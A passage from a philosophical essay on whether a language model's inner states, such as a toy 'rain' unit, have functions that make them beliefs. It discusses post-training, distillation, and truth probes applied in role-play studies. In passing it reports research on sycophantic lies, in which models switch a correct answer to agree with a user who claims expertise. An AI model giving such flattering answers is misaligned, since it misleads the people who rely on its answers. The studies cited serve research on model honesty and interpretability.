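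Part of this case arises without luck. A chatbot and its base model share the same pre-training, so wherever post-training left a state almost unchanged, the two models have nearly the same state despite their different histories.

### How far post-training reaches into a network

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several base models with their post-trained versions. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and recorded its activations. They then gave it a false statement with a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France," and replaced its activations, one at a time, with the recorded ones. If a replacement changed the model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", that activation carried the relevant knowledge.

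In Llama 3.1 8B, the important locations were almost the same before and after post-training. The correlation was at least 0.98 on each of seven sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, comparisons of numbers and translations from Spanish. The measure sets the weaker half of the range of effects to zero, so it could miss minor changes.

Du and colleagues also moved activations between the base and post-trained models. Base-model activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but transfers in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that the base model's representations still work after post-training, which also develops new ones. Post-training is the first stage to select these new representations, so they can get their functions from it even under the rule that favors the first stage.

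The four rules still disagree about the old representations, because the experiment shows that those representations survived but not why. The same is true of the direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. It was very similar in the base and post-trained models, and the researchers could use one model's direction to change the other's answers. But the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed considerably, and the base model's version had little effect in the post-trained model.

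A state can also survive post-training when it is no longer useful. Du and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Lee and colleagues examined a model after preference tuning had made its language less toxic. The vectors that promoted toxic language remained, but the model had learned to bypass them. If functions accumulate, these vectors still have the function of helping to predict toxic text. On the modern history theory, they may have lost that function.

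Some changes are easier to see in how a model's states relate to one another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies, in which a model had answered a science or mathematics question, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

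The probes scored 0.74 in two Llama base models but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Post-training had made the models' encoding of sycophantic lies less like their encoding of other falsehoods. This suggests that post-training can reorganize some states much more than others, so a rule that treats all of a model's states alike may be too crude.

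Ying and colleagues also pushed the activations of a post-trained model along different truth directions. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. The most general direction, which worked as a probe for every kind, slightly reduced performance. If the model doesn't use the general direction to answer questions, then rewarding correct answers probably didn't preserve that direction for tracking truth, even though it works as a probe.

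Better probe results after fine-tuning don't establish a new function either. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that training five models on wrong answers made it much easier for probes to tell honest and dishonest conditions apart, raising their scores by 0.16 to 0.28 on a scale like the one Ying and colleagues used. But the paper warns that the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning rather than a stronger representation of honesty.

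Probes can help show which training stage formed a state. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) asks when models learn to identify who did what to whom. It freezes a pre-trained model, trains only a probe on it, and compares the result with full fine-tuning. If the frozen model does well, pre-training encoded the information. But knowing where the information came from doesn't tell us what it is for. When the researchers disabled neurons that respond to the one who acts, they found that these neurons helped small models with the task but interfered with it in large ones.

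As with the map of Manhattan, a more direct test would be to damage a state and see which kind of training repairs it. Suppose we weaken U's connection to the output until the network gives "wet" a probability of only 0.5 on rainy days, and then resume training. Using the simple learning rules from earlier, with the reporter's errors random, the average upward push on the connection on a rainy day is:

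| Kind of training | Push on U's connection |
|---|---|
| Predicting the reporter's word | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Rewards from judges who saw the weather | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rewards from judges who go by the diary | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

All three would repair the connection, so the repair would show that training actively maintains U, but not whether it maintains U because U tracks rain. To find that out, we would again need predictable errors, such as errors on days when pipes burst.

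### Students, frozen parts and agents

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Suppose the teacher is a chatbot that learned from a perfect rain gauge but still mistakes burst pipes for rain on 20 of the 1,000 days. A student that states the weather correctly matches the teacher on only 980 days, and further training pushes it toward the teacher's mistakes. The teacher has the role that the reporter had in pre-training. If only the student's own training counts, its states seem to have the function of matching what the teacher would output.

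The student might also inherit functions from the teacher. Its answers are copies of the teacher's under Millikan's conditions, because it would have learned different answers if the teacher had given them. But copying the answers doesn't require copying the states that produced them, and a smaller student may have no unit that corresponds to U. If the student started with the teacher's weights, its U would be a copy of the teacher's U and would share that unit's earlier history.

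Developers can also check the teacher's answers and discard the 20 that don't match the rain gauge, so that the student learns only from correct ones. In that case, whether it rained helps explain which answers shaped the student, though the loss still compares the student's output only with the teacher's answers.

Reusing a network inside a larger system raises a different problem. Suppose a grower connects the diary network to a new network that controls whether a greenhouse roof is closed each day. The new network is trained on whether the plants get wet, while the diary network's weights stay frozen. The new network comes to respond to U because U tends to be high when it rains, but this training never changes how U responds to its inputs.

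An animal can make similar use of a signal that evolved for others. Suppose birds take cover when they overhear the monkeys' eagle call. The call's function is to warn monkeys, but taking cover benefits the birds only if there is an eagle, so a state in a bird's brain could represent an eagle. In the same way, a state in the new network could represent rain while U keeps its old content.

Under Papineau's rule, U itself might also represent rain for the new network, since rain makes closing the roof worthwhile. Under Millikan's theory it wouldn't, because the part that produces U has never had the function of helping the new network.

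Developers sometimes continue to train the part they reuse, which adds to its training history. LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text, is fine-tuned from the language model Vicuna-7B, which is itself fine-tuned from LLaMA2-7B. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores Vicuna's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, for how closely they relate to truthfulness, and applies those scores to LLaVA-1.5. If a head still does the same job two generations later, the intervening rounds of training may have kept it because it does that job, or they may have put no pressure on it to change.

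The parts of an agent may also get their contents from different histories, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. Suppose a language model writes "wet" or "dry" in a memory file, and a planner reads the file to decide whether to hold a picnic outdoors. If training on the success of the picnics changes only the planner, the language model is in the same position as the frozen diary network. If it changes both, it favors notes that help the planner and a planner that uses the notes well. The model and the planner then share the kind of history that Millikan describes in beavers, and the note can represent rain even if the language model first learned only to predict words.

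This shared history could end abruptly, because developers can replace one part of an agent without retraining the others. If they installed a new language model, the planner would still have the function of keeping picnics dry, but the new model would have no history of helping it. Its first notes might be as accurate as the old ones. On Millikan's theory, though, they could represent rain only if the new model had acquired a suitable function in its own training, or if people's use of the words "wet" and "dry" gave the notes their meaning.

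## Whether a function to carry information is a function to be true

Imagine that judges who saw the weather have trained the chatbot, and unit U now has the function of carrying information about rain. That function alone doesn't make U like a belief, because a state can be about rain without being supposed to be true. Someone planning a picnic, for example, might suppose that it will rain, to work out what to pack. The supposition can do its job even if the day stays dry, whereas a belief with the same content would be mistaken.

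### What beliefs do for their users

Teleosemanticists explain the difference by how the rest of the system uses a state. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, a desire has the function of helping to bring about what it represents. My desire to stay dry performs its function by getting me to stay dry. A belief has no particular effect that it is supposed to bring about. If I believe that it is raining, I may take an umbrella, put out a bucket to collect water, or cancel a walk, depending on what I want. The belief is supposed to be true because each of these different actions works as planned only if it is raining.

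I can draw the same inferences from a supposition as from a belief, but for a different purpose. If I suppose that it will rain, I might conclude that we would need a tent, and this conclusion can be correct and useful even if the day is dry. But if content depends on the conditions for success, we need some other explanation of why the supposition is about rain. Papineau could say that suppositions reuse concepts that already have contents because of their role in beliefs and desires. This answer would make it hard for a base model to have suppositions about rain without also having some beliefs, since without them it would have no contents to reuse.

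Pushmi-pullyu representations, such as the hen's food call, also fall short of beliefs. The call can be false, but it has only one use. If U only raises the probability of "wet", it is at best like the call. U would be more like a belief if the network could use it to answer "wet" when asked for the truth, "dry" when asked to lie, and "take a coat" when asked for advice.

Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. But they think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these inconclusive, partly because a model's outputs can change with the wording of a prompt.

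### Selection for usefulness

One objection is that selection favors states for being useful, and a state can be useful without being true. Artiga describes red-backed salamanders, which look for food less when they detect an odor that usually comes from predators. Suppose a salamander loses 1 unit of food by hiding, while being caught would be as bad as losing 100. If hiding always works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. An odor that comes from a predator one time in 20 should therefore make the salamander hide every time, even though 19 of 20 alarms are false. Salamanders that waited for better evidence would make fewer mistakes, but predators would eat more of them.

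Tyler Burge argues more generally, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), that accuracy is not a biological function. Biological functions are practical contributions to survival and reproduction. An accurate state doesn't help an animal unless it leads to useful behavior, and inaccurate states can lead to useful behavior too. Burge concludes that we can't explain what it is for a state to be accurate by saying that it fulfills a biological function. He still thinks animals' perceptions can be accurate or inaccurate, but he doesn't think this needs to be explained in terms of anything more basic.

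Teleosemanticists can reply that the salamander's state still represents a predator and is usually false, like the monkeys' eagle calls. As Artiga points out, the conditions for success only have to hold often enough for the trait to evolve.

They can also reply to Burge that being accurate may be a means to a practical benefit, just as pumping blood is. If a mechanism for forming beliefs has helped animals by producing true ones, producing true beliefs can be its function. This seems right, but it applies only where the benefit came from the truth of the beliefs. If a flattering belief about oneself helps by making one more confident, its truth doesn't explain the benefit.

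The more uses a state has, the more its accuracy should matter. The salamander's alarm can err on the side of caution because it serves only one decision. A zoologist might use the same belief about a snake to avoid it, to photograph it or to count the snakes in the area, and a bias that helped with avoiding it would make the count inaccurate. The zoologist would do better with an unbiased estimate, weighing the consequences of error separately for each decision.

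There is some evidence that capable language models behave in this way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases from three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, sometimes with stated costs or betting odds. The researchers then inferred a single number z, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

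log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β depend on the question. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Those models' decisions also came close to following a threshold on z, while weaker models were much less consistent.

This is what we would expect if one estimate guided many decisions. But the researchers inferred z from the models' answers, so it might not correspond to any one inner state. It could also be an estimate of what a doctor would say about a patient rather than whether the patient has kidney disease.

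In pre-training, the loss itself gives the network no reason to err on the side of caution. Training moves the probability of "wet" toward the rate at which the reporter actually writes it, so the network gains nothing by exaggerating. The loss rewards accuracy only about which word the reporter writes.

Post-training can reintroduce unequal penalties for errors. Suppose a developer penalizes the chatbot ten times as much for missing rain as for a false alarm, and U starts to go up on more days. U might still represent rain and now be wrong more often. Or its content might have changed, as Cappelen and Dever suggest about their program for assessing loans. They argue that once the program detects costly defaults, the defaults it misses because they cost little are no longer errors. The first description seems better for U, because a high U still helps the chatbot only when it is raining,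 whereas in the loan case the size of the loss also helps explain which answers were successful.

### Targets without truth conditions

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree that selection can direct an animal's responses at things in the world, but they deny that this gives any of its states truth conditions. Selection can explain why a frog's snap is aimed at flies and why missing counts as a failure, but a missed snap isn't false. In their view, selection for responding to certain things doesn't make the frog take those things to be any particular way. They think truth conditions arise only with social practices such as language, in which people can correct one another.

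Millikan can reply that a mismatch between the dance a bee followed and the location of the nectar can sometimes explain the bee's wasted flight. Such a mismatch is more like an error than a missed snap is. Hutto and Myin could accept this explanation but deny that the mismatch amounts to falsehood. The dispute is then largely about what we should require for something to count as true or false. If we only want to explain why the bee went to the wrong place, a mismatch seems to be enough.

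On Hutto and Myin's view, a language model's outputs might be better candidates for having truth conditions than its inner states are. The sentence "It rained on Tuesday" belongs to a practice in which people correct one another, while the inner state U is more like a state in the frog. Training on people's corrections might connect U with this practice, but to give U truth conditions it would have to do more than direct U at a new target.

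### Predication and commitment

Even if U represents rain, a high activation may not attribute rain to any particular day. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar problem about a program that outputs "Lucie is high risk". We could explain how the output refers to Lucie and to being high risk without explaining how it attributes the risk to her. Philosophers call this attribution predication.

Cappelen and Dever propose that a mental act is an act of predication if its function is to give rise to judgments that guide action. They borrow an example from Peter Hanks in which trainers lace TNT with sugar, and wasps learn to fly to things that smell of TNT and try to extract the sugar. On Hanks's view, a wasp that flies to an object thereby attributes the smell to it. Similarly, if the chatbot combined U with an activation that registers "Tuesday" in order to answer questions about that day, it might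 attribute rain to Tuesday.

But a state may predicate something without being supposed to be true. Scott Soames points out that we can imagine something as red without committing ourselves to its being red. Hanks disagrees because he thinks acts of predication are themselves true or false. Cappelen and Dever adopt Soames's view for the sake of argument but don't settle what would commit a machine to what it predicates. If Soames is right, a model writing a novel could represent a Tuesday in the story as rainy without being committed to any real rain.

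### A novel, a character and a question

The chatbot might use U in at least three kinds of task, and its success depends on something different in each:

| Task | What U has to match |
|---|---|
| Continue a novel | the weather in the story |
| Speak as a character who is wrong about the weather | the character's opinion |
| Tell a user whether it is raining, with a judge who is outdoors | the actual weather |

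If training kept U because it helped with all three, the simplest explanation of its success is that it matched the weather in whatever situation the text described or the speaker had in mind. U would then be somewhat like the concept of rain, which people use in beliefs, suppositions and stories. It would have content, but a high U while the network was reading a chapter set in the rain would not be an error, even if the actual weather was dry.

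The network could still have a more complex state that is supposed to be true. Suppose another unit, F, is high when the chatbot is answering a factual question, and a later part of the network needs both F and U to be high to produce the answer "It is raining." If training selected this arrangement for giving correct answers, the combination of high F and high U would have the function of occurring only when it is raining. The network might also keep the facts and a character's opinions in separate activations, which would help it write a story in which a character insists that it is dry outside and then gets wet in the rain.

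Experiments on role-play provide some evidence that models do keep them apart. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim that light waves travel through a luminiferous aether. A probe scored each statement on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. They also had the model assert the statement in character, then told it that many experts disagree. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

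| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Stood by the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions answered in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer method meant to instill the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |

After the lighter training, the model stood by true statements from the person's era 65% of the time. When it retracted a false one, it often stayed in character. This suggests that light role-play changes what a model says but has little effect on what it registers as true, while deeper training can change both.

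Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a case where the two are harder to separate. They identified a direction in a model's activations that distinguished factual answers from false ones, then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to make strange claims, including one where it ended up describing itself as a god. The direction still distinguished factual from false answers to basic science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so false answers now looked factual. A science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

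The difference may be that the replayed conversations contained claims the model seemed to have made itself, whereas a prompt to play Darwin need not mention the aether. The experiments also used different models and questions, so we can't be sure. Probes don't show whether any part of the network that uses the state depends on its being true. We could test this by reversing the state while the model writes a novel and then while it answers a factual question, and seeing which outputs get worse. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along such a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

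### Tests for truth

The probes in these studies are designed to detect a state that marks a sentence as true or false, whatever the sentence is about. Such a state is different from U and could have the role I gave to F, which is to separate what the network treats as fact from what it treats as fiction.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether a state of this kind is like a belief:

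- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: a sentence and its negation get opposite values, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to output.

Each is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. In their earlier work, probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated sentences. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true, but people are much more likely to write the first, so negations help to separate whether a sentence is true from whether it is likely to appear in text.

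Some of these failures may depend on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements about cities at each of a model's 32 layers. Probes from layers 4–10 ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, placing false ones above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

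Being true is harder to separate from being widely believed, because researchers need test statements whose truth is settled, and most people accept settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a probe might pass such tests even if it detects what is both true and believed by most Westerners. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says that its probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

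The statements about the aether are false but were once widely believed. After the lighter training, statements of this kind scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before, so they had already scored about 0.38, well above the average of 0 for ordinary falsehoods. The model may have been less sure that they were false, or the probe may partly detect how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence. But they found that the direction separating what a historical figure would have believed from what the figure would have rejected was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the character's opinions.

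*Social Priors* (2026) tests a single truth direction, identified before fine-tuning and not adjusted afterwards, across 15 fine-tuned versions of a model. The direction scored 0.94–1.00 at separating ordinary true statements from false ones, on the scale Ying and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5. The study also compared the claims each version had come to accept with three rival sets of claims. Negating the claims lowered the scores of the accepted set and raised those of the rival sets in all 12 testable cases. The direction therefore seems to register what a model accepts, as a measure of belief should, but a state can do this even if training never selected it for being true.

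Millière and Buckner suggest testing for use by checking whether a model's errors occur when the relevant state has the wrong value, and whether correcting the state also corrects the output. If the chatbot wrongly says that Tuesday was dry, and raising U makes it say "wet", that is some evidence that U had misrepresented the weather. If U was already high and the chatbot was playing a character, something else must have caused the false answer. But we can apply this test only if we already know what U is supposed to match, and that requires a theory of U's function.

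A state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and still have a function other than being true. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation of how a truth direction might arise in pre-training. True statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Suppose half of all passages come from careful writers, who make true statements 95% of the time, and half from careless writers, who do so 30% of the time. After one true statement, the chance that the next is true is about 79%, and after a false one it is about 34%. A network that registers whether a statement is true can therefore better predict the next one.

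This can lead pre-training to select a state that marks statements as true. But if careful writers all share a mistake, the network will predict their text better by marking the mistake as true. The state helps prediction by agreeing with careful writers, and its marks are usually correct because those writers are usually right.

Herrmann and Levinstein also think a model might track truth as a means of predicting text, but they compare this with humans, who they say track truth as a by-product of a process that favors reproduction. The difference between a means and a by-product may not matter much for measuring beliefs, but on a selected-function theory, tracking truth could be a function only if it is a means.

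One could investigate this by training two networks on text in which careful writers share a false belief, such as that a certain bridge is safe. In the first network's text, nothing happens to the bridge, while in the second's, later passages report that it collapsed, but the writers blame the weather and continue to call the bridge safe. If only the second network marked "the bridge is safe" as false, that would suggest pre-training can select for truth over agreement with careful writers when the facts leave other traces in the text.
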